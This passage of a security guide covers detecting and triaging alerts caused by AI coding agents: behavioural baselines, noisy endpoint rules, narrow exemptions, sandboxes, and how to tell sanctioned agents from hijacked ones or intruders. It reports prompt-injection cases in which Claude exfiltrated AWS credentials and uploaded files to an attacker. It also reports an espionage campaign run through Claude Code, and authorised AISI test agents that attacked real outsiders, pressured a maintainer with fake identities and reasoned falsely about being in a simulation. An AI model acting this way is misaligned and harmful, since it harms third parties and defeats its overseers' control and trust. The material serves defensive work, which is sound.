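| Decision tree | Patterns learned from examples | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

Where a detector's total is lower, it couldn't classify the remaining runs. The decision tree flagged the fewest harmless runs in the table, but it could classify only 23 of the 55 attacks, so it caught 27% of all 55.

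STIDE, which builds its baseline from the order of system calls, caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the harmless runs, because an agent's sequences are nearly always new in some respect. AIDE flagged exactly the 32 harmless runs in which the agent had updated its own files, so it was detecting file changes rather than attacks.

Using a separate baseline for each kind of work cut false alarms modestly, from 10 to 7. But each baseline had only 35 to 51 training runs and used the size and timing of writes, which vary with the agent's route. The result is therefore weak evidence against conditioning baselines on a role that has thousands of sessions and steadier features. Chen and colleagues did not test baselines conditioned on a declared task.

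The four kinds of work are not a representative sample of what companies do with agents, so the rates may differ in practice. At 20,000 sessions a day, even the decision tree's 5% false-alert rate would produce 1,000 false alerts. Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, making updates to an agent's own files a separate step, for example through a trusted program that accepts or rejects each change. Any write that bypassed this program would be suspicious, whatever its size or timing.

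### Baselines in live products

Microsoft's Entra learns what is normal for each agent that has an Entra agent identity. Microsoft lists six detections that can mark an agent as risky. One records that an administrator has confirmed a compromise, and another matches known attack patterns. The remaining four can all have innocent causes:

| Detection | What triggers it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
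| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach a resource it doesn't usually use | A new task |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | A larger job, or repeated attempts after an error |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach something it isn't authorised to use | A wrong guess about where the data is |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent acts for a user whom Entra considers risky | A false alarm about the user |

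As of May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described all six agent detections as "offline", meaning Entra calculates them after the event. Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with five to ten minutes for real-time ones. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, an independent tracker of changes to the documentation, had recorded no move to real-time detection for agents by early August, so all six are probably still offline.

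An offline detection couldn't have stopped an export as fast as the one in the Drift theft, though it might have shortened the investigation. It can help against an intruder who returns over several days, because a company can set Entra to automatically block agents with a high risk level.

Microsoft's guidance says this blocking leaves legitimate agents unaffected. That would be true only if the detections never flagged one.

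Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that reports attacks on agents in near-real time. But the service looks for threats such as malicious programs and known attack tools, which it can detect without a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour.

Salesforce's system also raises alerts after the event, 12 to 24 hours later. If it raises only 30 alerts a day, it flags at most 0.25% of the roughly 12,000 agents active each day. But the team tunes the system to raise a chosen number of alerts, so the low count mostly reflects where they set the threshold. The summary doesn't include the share of attacks the system catches at that threshold.

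As of December 2026, no published study appears to give a false-positive rate for agent baselines in live companies. A company can estimate its own fairly easily by running the detector for a few weeks without sending alerts to analysts, then counting the flagged sessions. If only one session in 20,000 is malicious, the share of sessions flagged is close to the false-positive rate. If the detector flags none of 3,000 independent sessions, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Sessions from the same few agents resemble each other, so in practice the company needs more than 3,000.

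The detection rate is harder to measure because real attacks are rare. A company has to stage some, as Salesforce plans to do before it lets its system shut down sessions automatically. The measured rate will depend on how closely the staged attacks resemble real ones.

### How long to learn

Many security teams want to detect unusual agent behaviour but struggle to establish what is normal, according to *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report on a study by the security company Abnormal AI.

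Salesforce expects a new agent to raise many false alarms for about 14 days. The speakers recommend warning analysts, who may stop trusting the system if they get a flood of bad alerts on the first day. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page on the same wiki, notes that no published study has established the best length for this period.

It makes more sense to measure the baseline period in sessions than in days. After 14 days, an agent that runs once a week has only two sessions, and an accounting agent that started on the 3rd of the month has not yet closed the monthly accounts. Until an agent has enough sessions of its own, the company can use the baseline for its role and restrict the agent's permissions further.

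An attack during the learning period can become part of the baseline. Axelsson warned that an attacker can teach a detector to accept hostile activity as ordinary. Before a company relies on a new baseline, someone should check the resources and destinations in it against the agent's stated purpose.

### Re-learning after a change

An update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. The agent may read more files before acting because it has a new model, check supplier contracts because its prompt has changed, or connect to another system through a new tool. Every updated agent may raise alerts if the company keeps the old baseline, but if the company builds a new one from whatever happens next, it may record an attack already under way as normal behaviour.

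A safer way to re-learn would be:

1. Run the new version on saved tasks in a test environment and note what changes.
2. Move a few agents to the new version and leave the rest on the old one. If only the updated invoice agents start reading contracts, the update is a likely cause. If an agent on the old version does it too, something else is going on.
3. Start a baseline for the new version that borrows from the old one until it has enough sessions.
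4. Leave out any session under investigation, and wait before learning from the others.
5. Require a person's approval before the baseline accepts new privileges, new outside destinations or access to secrets.

The wait gives the company time to discover an intrusion and remove it from the data. In the Drift case, 14 days would have been long enough for Cloudflare but not for Salesloft, where the intrusion began months before the theft. But a longer wait leaves the baseline out of date for longer after each update.

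Some methods make it hard to correct the baseline if the training data turns out to contain an attack. TraceAegis, for example, never discards a relationship between tools once it has added it, so a company would have to rebuild the baseline without the attack runs.

The company should relearn an agent's baseline only after a change that matches an approved release. In Chen and colleagues' attacks, the hijacked agent's instructions change, so a detector that started afresh whenever an instruction file changed would erase the history that could have exposed the attacker's change. Model providers may also update a model without changing its name, so the company should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one.

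Analysts' decisions also affect what a baseline accepts. In Entra, "Confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" closes the alert but lets the system flag such activity again. If a user explains that an unusual download was for a one-off task, dismissing the alert is the better choice.

A baseline that always covers the past 14 days can miss gradual changes. If an agent sends 5% more data out each day, no single day looks unusual, but after 60 days it sends almost 19 times as much as at the start. A company can catch this by also comparing the agent with a fixed baseline from its last approved release. The increase may just reflect a growing business, which the agent's owner should be able to confirm.

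It isn't known how well such precautions work against a patient attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

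## Adjusting detection rules that agents set off

Fixed rules need no learning period, so a company can use them from an agent's first day. But security vendors wrote many of these rules when hardly anyone except intruders did things like decrypt a browser's saved passwords with PowerShell. Coding agents now do this during ordinary work, so the company has to decide how to handle the alerts from each rule.

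Analysts have little time for false alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, the security company Intezer classed only 0.43% of alerts as AI-related, but the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. For the rules that AI tools triggered most, 77% to 99% of the AI-related alerts were harmless.

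### What Sophos counted

Sophos's study, published in July 2026, uses records from the company's Windows endpoint software over seven days in June. Sophos looked for rules that fired on something a coding agent had started. It counted machines instead of events, so an agent that triggered the same rule 50 times on one laptop counted once.

Some of the rules block an action, while others silently record it. The two kinds fired on quite different activity:

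| What the rules look for | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access: reading stored passwords and keys | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution: running code the way intruders do | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion: hiding from security software | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control: contacting a server that could direct an attack | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

Another 4.1% of blocking hits came from a stricter protection mode, which stopped agents from running programs that few other computers had run. None of these programs appeared malicious. The mode would also block a program that an agent had just compiled, because no other computer would have run it.

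These percentages are shares of the agent-related hits, not rates per machine. The table could look the same whether agents triggered blocking rules on one laptop in ten or one in 10,000. A company can therefore use it to decide which rules to examine first, but not to estimate how many alerts to expect.

The percentages probably come from small counts. Sophos published no counts, but the four rules' shares within credential access (42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%) match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47, the smallest total that fits. The published shares of blocking hits match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. This is only an inference, because larger totals could round to the same figures. If it is right, credential access still clearly leads, but one more machine would move a share by one or two percentage points.

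### Four alerts and their causes

The credential rule that fires most often detects programs asking Windows to decrypt the passwords and cookies saved in a browser. It fired on a browser skill from the popular GStack pack that Claude Code was using. The skill's PowerShell command has Windows decrypt a piece of text for the current user and prints the result. The command doesn't show what the decrypted data is for, so the rule can't distinguish the skill from a password thief.

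In another case that looked worse, Claude Code shut down the running browser processes one by one, then started a Python script named `decrypt_wp_pass.py` that read the browser's credential stores. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which shows the systems and user names for which Windows has stored credentials, but not the passwords. Intruders use this command to find other systems they can reach. Sophos left open whether the activity was malicious, but said the `cmdkey` command alone would be enough for one of its analysts to call the customer.

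The third case is the Python download, in which Codex switched from certutil to bitsadmin. Sophos's software blocked all of its attempts over about ten minutes. The rules fired because intruders use both tools to fetch malware, so one harmless download task produced a series of alerts.

In the last example, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran a PowerShell script that tried to write a second script into the Windows startup folder. Windows runs whatever is in that folder each time the user signs in, so an intruder can use it to make a program run again after a restart. The second script's file name suggested that it would launch an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm this.

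Sophos concludes that vendors should adjust some rules for known agents but leave others unchanged when the activity they detect is risky whoever does it. In a case from Intezer that supports this, an agent that needed one token wrote every secret in a Mac's keychain, where macOS stores passwords, to a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but until somebody deleted the file, other programs running under that account could probably have read it.

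### What to do with a noisy rule

A company can deal with each noisy rule in four steps:

1. Count the rule's hits over the past month, separating those with an agent among the parent processes from the rest. Count the machines and the tasks as well, since one blocked task can raise ten alerts.
2. Ask whether the agent needs the action itself or only its result. Codex needed Python, but it didn't need certutil.
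3. Choose a response. If the agent can get the result another way, change its setup. If the rule matches an incidental detail, narrow the rule. If the action is common in ordinary work but useful to know about in an investigation, lower the severity. If it is dangerous whoever does it, leave the rule alone.
4. Test any change on last month's records, and stage the attack that the rule is meant to catch, once by hand and once through an agent.

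The count matters because alerts from agents can hide how well a rule works elsewhere. Suppose a rule raises 200 alerts a month, 180 of them under coding agents, and the only real attacks are two among the other 20. One alert in 100 is genuine overall, but one in ten is if analysts handle the 20 separately. They still can't simply close the other 180, because an intruder may be working through an agent.

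Applied to Sophos's examples, the steps give these results:

| What the rule saw | Does the agent need it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell decrypting browser credentials | It needs a logged-in browser, but not the employee's own | Change the setup: give the agent a separate browser profile with a test account. Keep the block |
| A program listing stored credentials | Hardly ever | Leave the rule alone, and ask the user what the task was |
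| certutil and bitsadmin downloading an installer | It needs Python, but not these tools | Change the setup: supply Python through an approved route. Keep the block, and group the repeated attempts into one alert |
| A script written to the startup folder | Rarely, and its purpose here is unknown | Leave the rule alone, and examine the script |

None of the four calls for a weaker rule, but an older PowerShell rule does. Sophos wrote it more than five years ago to catch a way of formatting text that attackers used as a mild disguise, and agents now routinely produce similar formatting. The formatting is harmless in itself, so Sophos has already narrowed the rule.

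#### Severity

Severity labels on detection rules were usually set with intruders in mind. In Intezer's analysis, one rule at one customer accounted for 55% of all alerts with a critical verdict. The rule flagged Expand.exe, a Windows tool for unpacking files, as a sign that an intruder was copying tools between machines, but the activity came from a coding agent setting up a shell. Lowering the severity makes sense here, provided the event stays in the log. Elastic similarly treats the number of programs an agent starts as background noise, but would keep alerts on tunnels and lasting background jobs at high severity.

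Some rules also detect problems they weren't written for. ClickFix is a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste a harmful command into their own computer. Intezer found that only 37% of the AI-related alerts from a ClickFix rule were harmless, because the rule also fired on agents that developers had started with permission checks switched off. Switching off the checks is a security weakness, but it isn't ClickFix. A company could write a separate rule for it and send those alerts to the agent's owner. The ClickFix rule could then ignore the agent's launch but still cover the commands that follow.

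### Why a broad exemption is dangerous

Exempting everything that an agent's process starts is the quickest way to silence these alerts, but it also silences them when an attacker controls the agent.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher posing as a colleague persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The program was genuine and a real employee had started it, so a detection rule that exempted everything under claude.exe would have missed the theft.

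An intruder who controls an employee's account can start the installed agent and have it run their commands without a hidden prompt. If a detection rule exempts the agent by file name alone, the intruder can also give their own program that name.

The Hacker News, in its article on the Sophos study, suggests narrowing execution rules by the agent's parent process, its project or temporary folder, or the reputation of the download source. Each of these is weak alone. For example, Cursor tried to write to the startup folder using a script in the user's temporary folder, so exempting the temporary folder could have let the write through. The article advises against giving agents an exemption for credential stores.

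Vendors sometimes ask for broad exemptions too. Cursor's *Endpoint Security Configuration* tells customers to exclude three of its programs and several folders from security software on Windows, because slow file scans can make the agent fail at startup. Cursor calls this low-risk because its files are signed programs and bundled code. But one of the folders contains user data and settings, and any program running under the employee's account can normally write there, so an intruder could use it to store tools that won't be scanned.

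Mimecast's *Best practices for using Incydr with EDR software* gives the opposite advice about Mimecast's own monitoring software, which also triggers alerts. It advises customers to tell their security team about the software but not to create exclusions in advance. A company where Cursor starts slowly could do the same at first, then exclude only the program files that cause the delay.

### A safer exemption

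An exemption should apply to one rule and specify who may do what, to which target and until when. The installer for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, is a good candidate for an exemption. According to Intezer, the genuine installer set off a ransomware rule at several companies because it unpacks files and starts an updater that replaces them.

| Part of the exemption | Too broad | Safer |
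|---|---|---|
| Rule | All rules | The ransomware rule only |
| Identity | Any program called "Claude Setup.exe" | A file with Anthropic's valid signature, in a version the company has approved |
| Action | Anything the installer starts | The installer running its own signed updater |
| Target | Any folder | Claude's program folder |
| Expiry | None | 90 days, or the next version if that comes sooner |

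A code signature shows who published a program but not who started it or whose instructions it follows. An exemption for an agent should therefore rely more on limits to its actions and targets than on the program's identity. If the exemption covers a script, it should include the script's fingerprint, because an agent that can edit the script could otherwise put anything in it and still be exempt.

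An exemption for a web domain can also be too broad. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed this because the traffic went to api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs to reach. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. An exemption for uploads should specify the receiving account as well as the domain.

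Narrow exemptions take more work because somebody has to renew them when a new version changes the file paths and fingerprints. If they forget, the false alarms return, but the company isn't left with an exemption that nobody remembers. The exemption should suppress only the alert and keep the record, so an investigator can still find the event.

### Restricting the agent instead

A company can often avoid exempting an agent from detection rules by restricting what the agent can do. Some restrictions block a command before it starts, so the endpoint software has nothing to flag. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, but the command still runs. A rule that looks for certutil with a web address may therefore still fire, and if the download fails, the agent may try other tools, which could set off more alerts.

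#### Permission checks

Many alerts come from agents that developers start with a flag such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets Claude Code act without asking for permission. Intezer found that these sessions were the largest source of false positives. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was running with this flag when it listed the stored credentials. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, and administrators can block it centrally.

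Going back to asking users to approve every command may not reduce the noise much. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, so most of the same commands would probably still run. Developers would also lose time answering the prompts.

In auto mode, Claude Code's current default, a second model reviews many commands before they run. It blocks actions such as downloading and immediately running code, printing live credentials, and opening tunnels to the internet. The reviewing model normally receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the text of files or web pages, which makes it harder for hidden instructions to mislead it. Anthropic reports that auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user asked for, but gives no figure for endpoint alerts.

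The review adds a short delay to shell commands and, on some plans, uses tokens that the customer pays for. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A company whose developers often reach that limit has to list its trusted systems in the settings, or the developers will again have to approve prompts frequently.

#### Approved routes

An agent is less likely to try downloading tools or packages with certutil if it has an easier way to get them. The company can install common tools in advance, run an internal copy of the package indexes, and list both in the instructions the agent reads at the start of each session. A certutil alert is then more likely to indicate an intruder.

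OpenAI (2026) restricts its own staff's use of Codex in a similar way. The agent must run in a sandbox, where it may contact expected domains on a list but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Narrow rules, each with a written justification, let it run some harmless commands outside the sandbox, such as those for viewing proposed code changes. The drawback is that the lists need maintenance and projects have to wait whenever they need a new domain.

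#### Sandboxes on Windows

All of Sophos's data came from Windows, where sandboxing is harder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. To isolate the agent on Windows, a developer has to run it in WSL 2, a container or a virtual machine. Zed, a code editor with an agent, has the same limitation.

Codex does have a native Windows sandbox, which runs commands under one of two separate Windows accounts, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Commands can write only to approved folders, and a firewall rule blocks all outside connections for one of the accounts. The sandbox should also help with Sophos's other examples. Windows encrypts browser passwords for the employee's account, so a command under a different account shouldn't be able to decrypt them, and the startup folder is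 normally outside the approved folders. Endpoint records would also show the sandbox account's name, so an analyst could tell the agent's commands from the employee's.

The sandbox does less to protect secrets in ordinary files, because Codex needs to read nearly everything the employee can. An administrator can make particular files unreadable, and OpenAI recommends doing this for local secrets. Setting up the sandbox also requires administrator rights, which many employees don't have. OpenAI offers a weaker mode for companies whose policies prevent the full setup.

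#### What sandboxes cost

Sandboxes can save developers time. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

But sandboxing may stop ordinary tools from working. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported that the agent's sandbox broke name lookups, failed to start some shells and made searches hang. A frustrated developer may then exclude a whole tool from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a broad exclusion such as `docker *` covers everything the tool can do. If the tool reads its instructions from a file in the project folder, the agent can rewrite that file and run the result without sandbox restrictions.

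By default, Claude may also retry a failed command outside its sandbox. In the mode that skips permissions, it does this without asking for approval, so a company that relies on the sandbox needs to disable the retry as well.

Virtual machines isolate agents most strongly but, like containers, can hide them from endpoint software. Anthropic says corporate security teams asked why their products couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. From outside, the machine looks like a single process. Administrators can export its event logs afterwards, but that isn't live monitoring. If a company moves its agents into such machines, it will probably get far fewer alerts even if the agents behave as before.

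## Deciding whether an alert is an agent at work, a hijacked agent or an intruder

Even well-tuned rules leave alerts that a person has to judge. Suppose one arrives at 10:20 because a program on build-14, the machine where test-runner runs, has sent three megabytes to an address that none of the company's agents has ever contacted. Any of the five actors could have sent the data. The analyst has an inventory, tokens, logs, a task record and a baseline, but reading everything about one session could take hours, so it matters where to start.

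### Five checks in order

It makes sense to start with evidence that is quick to look up and hard for an agent to alter, and to finish with the check that takes a colleague's time.

The analyst starts with the process that made the upload and traces it back through its parent processes. If the chain leads to test-runner, the upload didn't come from a thief using a copied token on another machine. If it leads to an agent missing from the inventory, that agent belongs to either an employee or an intruder. If it ends at a remote login, that suggests somebody started the program from another computer. If it ends at the operating system's job scheduler, the analyst has to find out who installed the job.

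The analyst next checks which credentials the session used and whether they belong on build-14. If a key-bound credential was used from its own machine, the analyst can rule out a thief who copied only the token, but not a hijacked agent or an intruder who controls build-14. A credential used from somewhere else is strong evidence of theft, once the analyst has excluded harmless causes such as a shared gateway.

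The analyst then compares the upload with the authorised task. If PAY-812 includes sending test results to an outside payment provider, and the address belongs to that provider, the upload is probably ordinary work. The analyst has to read the task in the company's own records, and should check who created it and how that person signed in.

If the task doesn't cover the upload, the analyst reads the agent's inputs, starting just before it deviated and working backwards through the session. If a web page or test result contains an instruction that matches the upload, that suggests hijacking. If there is no such instruction, the agent may have deviated on its own, or its user may have asked for the upload.

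Finally, the analyst asks Alice through a channel that her computer account doesn't control. A chat message could reach an intruder who has taken over her account, or an agent that reads her messages for her. A phone call to the number in the staff directory avoids this. Intruders make such calls too, so Alice needs a way to confirm who is calling.

| Actor | Lineage leads to | Credential and origin | Authorised task | Material just read | Owner's answer |
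|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned agent | A listed agent | Its own, on its usual machine | Covers the action | No outside instruction to do it | Describes a matching task |
| Unsanctioned agent | An unlisted agent | The employee's, on their usual machine | None on record | Often missing from the logs | Admits running it and explains the work |
| Hijacked agent | A listed agent | Its own, on its usual machine | Usually doesn't cover the action | An outside instruction that matches the action | Describes a task that doesn't include the action |
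| Intruder with an agent's stolen credentials | No agent, or no process on a company machine | The agent's, usually from an unfamiliar place | None for this session | Nothing | Knows nothing about it |
| Intruder's own agent | An unlisted program, or a connection from outside | Stolen or newly created | None | Usually out of the company's reach | Knows nothing about it |

Two cases don't fit neatly into the table. A sanctioned agent that goes wrong without an attacker looks like a hijacked one, except that nothing it read told it to act that way. If an intruder controls Alice's account and gives test-runner a plausible task, the first four columns look the same as they would for a sanctioned agent, and only Alice's answer could reveal the intruder. The analyst should therefore ask the owner about any dangerous action, even if it passed the earlier checks.

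No published study appears to have tested such an order of checks, so its error rate is unknown. The checks also depend on the company keeping all the necessary records. If agents share their users' accounts and nobody records the agents' tasks, the analyst has little to go on except the lineage and the owner's answer.

### The tunnel on a developer's Mac

Elastic's investigation of the Mac where Claude Code opened a tunnel shows how much an analyst can learn from endpoint records alone. Elastic arrived at the same laptop through two separate searches on 23 July 2026. One began with a domain contacted by a program running under the agent. The domain had a bad reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts on files and web addresses. The other search began with several behavioural alerts from the laptop, including one for an AI tool that had installed a persistent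 background job.

The laptop had already been raising alerts for three days:

| July 2026 | What happened | Why it didn't settle anything |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | Elastic's software classed a VPN program as malicious | Commercial VPN programs often trigger such verdicts |
| 21st | A Python script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service | It seemed to be fetching data, not sending it |
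| 21st | A general-purpose command touched a file where Claude Code keeps notes between sessions | The agent may have been updating its own notes |
| 22nd | Alerts about programs started by AI tools rose sharply | Most such programs are routine |

On the 23rd, a shell under Claude Code repeatedly requested a login page at a temporary public address until the page responded. It then sent a username and password and fetched a spending summary. Similar requests, including some for advertising figures, went to an address from a second tunnel provider. The session also opened the tunnel to a service on the laptop and installed several background jobs, including one that ran every 60 seconds.

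No single rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic could link the events because the shells descended from Claude Code and the same kinds of address recurred. For example, the session logged in at a tunnel address and later checked that a login page at such an address still responded. The names of the background jobs also began with the same application's name, followed by words such as "server", "tunnel" and "watchdog".

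Several details looked more suspicious than they were. The repeated requests resembled malware, which often contacts its controller at regular intervals, but a developer's script can also send repeated requests while it waits for a new tunnel to work. The domain had a bad reputation because criminals use the free service behind it, but developers use that service too. The script contained a Russian word for "check", which is very weak evidence of an intruder because many developers write Russian.

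Elastic left open whether the agent was helping its user reach a private dashboard or helping someone else get into it, and did not classify the activity as confirmed malware. It advises analysts to record both explanations when the evidence supports both.

The spending figures and the names of the background jobs make the dashboard explanation somewhat more likely. The remaining checks could have settled more, but Elastic doesn't report which task the user gave Claude Code, what the agent had read, or whether anyone asked the user about the dashboard. If the user recognised the dashboard and its password, the analyst could rule out theft, though the company would still have an unapproved login page on the internet. If the user knew nothing about it, the conversation with Claude Code could help show whether hostile text had hijacked the agent or an intruder had been typing the requests.

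Lineage can also help analysts resolve an alert quickly when they know the agent's normal behaviour. Elastic notes that a command that prints Claude Code's own access token from the Mac's keychain looks like credential theft, but Anthropic documents it as expected. On another machine, an agent in Cursor tried to dump the decrypted keychain and extract access tokens for other services. Elastic's software blocked the attempt, and the fact that Cursor was the parent process did not justify closing the alert.

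### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

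Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to an attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second.

The 80% to 90% figure is an estimate based on request volumes and patterns of activity, and "tactical work" has no standard unit. The figure is also of little use to victims, because Anthropic could see the group's conversations with Claude, while victims could see only the connections, logins and database queries that reached their own systems.

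Lineage would have helped some of the victims. The group ran commands from its own testing machines, so tracing a suspicious action on a victim's server would probably have led back to an incoming connection rather than a sanctioned agent. Once the intruders had moved between servers, though, that connection could have come from inside the victim's network.

The credential check looks more promising. Claude collected passwords and certificates in the victims' networks and tried them on one system after another. A certificate issued to a web server should not appear in a login to a container registry. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude also created a new user account to keep its access, which few ordinary tasks require.

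The task check would have been the most decisive, since none of the victims had authorised the work. But an analyst has to make that check against the company's own records. The intruders told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Somebody who read only the prompts could have mistaken the operation for a permitted test. An analyst who suspects that an alert comes from a security test should therefore call the colleague who commissions such tests, and not rely on anything the agent or its operator has written.

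Claude also sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, a mistake that might have been visible in the victims' logs. A series of failed logins with invented passwords would be a useful clue, but it could equally come from a sanctioned agent that gets a setting wrong.

### An authorised agent that attacked outsiders

In the espionage campaign, the intruders had no right to use the systems they entered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, had the opposite problem in July 2026, when its own authorised agents did the harmful work.

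AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of seven models on simulated company networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*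 (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct severe.

Checks of lineage and origin would have found nothing wrong at AISI, because the agents were its own and ran on its own machines. General security monitoring raised the alert when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The harmful activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

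Comparing the actions with the task would have distinguished them from ordinary agent work, since the challenge didn't involve deceiving real people. But AISI admits it hadn't specifically told the agents not to do so. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. An analyst has little to compare an action with when the task is as broad as "solve this challenge".

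No outsider had hijacked the agents, and AISI thinks they acted this way to complete the task. But one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. An analyst investigating one of these later runs would find an outside instruction that matched the agent's behaviour and might suspect an attacker. The analyst would have to compare runs to learn that another of AISI's agents had written it.

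The model's own reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An analyst who read such reasoning in a log could wrongly conclude that the agent had been confined to a test.

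Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the newer OpenAI model took unauthorised attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. These were simulated security tests with the filters off, so the rates don't apply to an agent that reconciles invoices. But the results mean that a company shouldn't rule out harmful conduct just because no attacker was involved.

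An analyst also has to ask the agents' owner whether they requested the specific activity, not only whether the agents are theirs. If a colleague had asked the AISI team whether the agents were theirs, the team could truthfully have said yes without revealing whether it had asked them to contact software maintainers.

For the maintainer, the same activity would belong in the table's last row, because the malicious code came from an unknown outsider's agent. The agent was authorised at AISI, but that made no difference to the project it attacked.

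### What speed and regularity can show

Anthropic argues that the espionage campaign's tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Anthropic already knew that Claude was making the requests, so this is a reasonable argument about how little the people did. But a company can't conclude from speed alone that activity is an intrusion, because a sanctioned agent can also act several times a second.

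Anthropic also saw the whole operation, while each victim saw only its own part. If the group made three requests a second, spread evenly over 30 targets, each target would receive one every ten seconds, a rate a person could manage by hand.

An alert for unusually fast sessions is well worth reading when the account belongs to an employee who uses no agents, but almost worthless when it belongs to a sanctioned agent such as test-runner. Suppose one session in 20,000 on either kind of account is an attack by an intruder's agent, and 90% of these attacks exceed one action a second. If only 0.01% of the employees' ordinary sessions are that fast, about 31% of the fast sessions on their accounts are attacks. If 60% of the sanctioned agents' ordinary sessions are that fast, only about one in 13,000 of the fast sessions on their accounts is an attack.

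Regular timing also suggests that software is at work without showing whose software it is. The background job on Elastic's Mac ran every minute, as both harmless monitoring scripts and malware do. An intruder can also add random delays, although this gives up some of the advantage of using an agent.

There is some evidence that agent-run attacks are currently easy to notice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds the attack frameworks now in use noisy and that they search exhaustively. The agency warns that future versions may be built for stealth.

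Much of this noise probably occurs at a company's edge, where the frameworks try one internet-facing service after another. No sanctioned agent should be doing that from outside, so the company can detect it without telling two agents apart. The noise is less helpful once an intruder's agent uses a sanctioned agent's internal account. The analyst should then look at how many systems unrelated to the sanctioned agent's task the intruder's agent tries to access, which is more informative than the number of actions per second.

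### How far the odds have changed

The NCSC published its warning on 24 November 2026. It had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They mostly used frameworks originally made for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Among the frameworks, ARTEX received the most attention.

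*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for further activity by agents or people.

The change is recent. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that as late as 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC later warned of the rise but gave no figure for it, so a company can't simply multiply its own estimate.

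Even a large rise in attacks would leave most agent alerts harmless. In Intezer's data from earlier in the year, about one AI-related alert in 4,900 was a real attack. If attacks tripled and the number of harmless alerts stayed the same, the rate would be about one in 1,600. If harmless alerts grew faster than attacks because more employees started using agents, any single alert would be less likely to be an attack, even though the company was more likely to be attacked.

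### When to pause an agent

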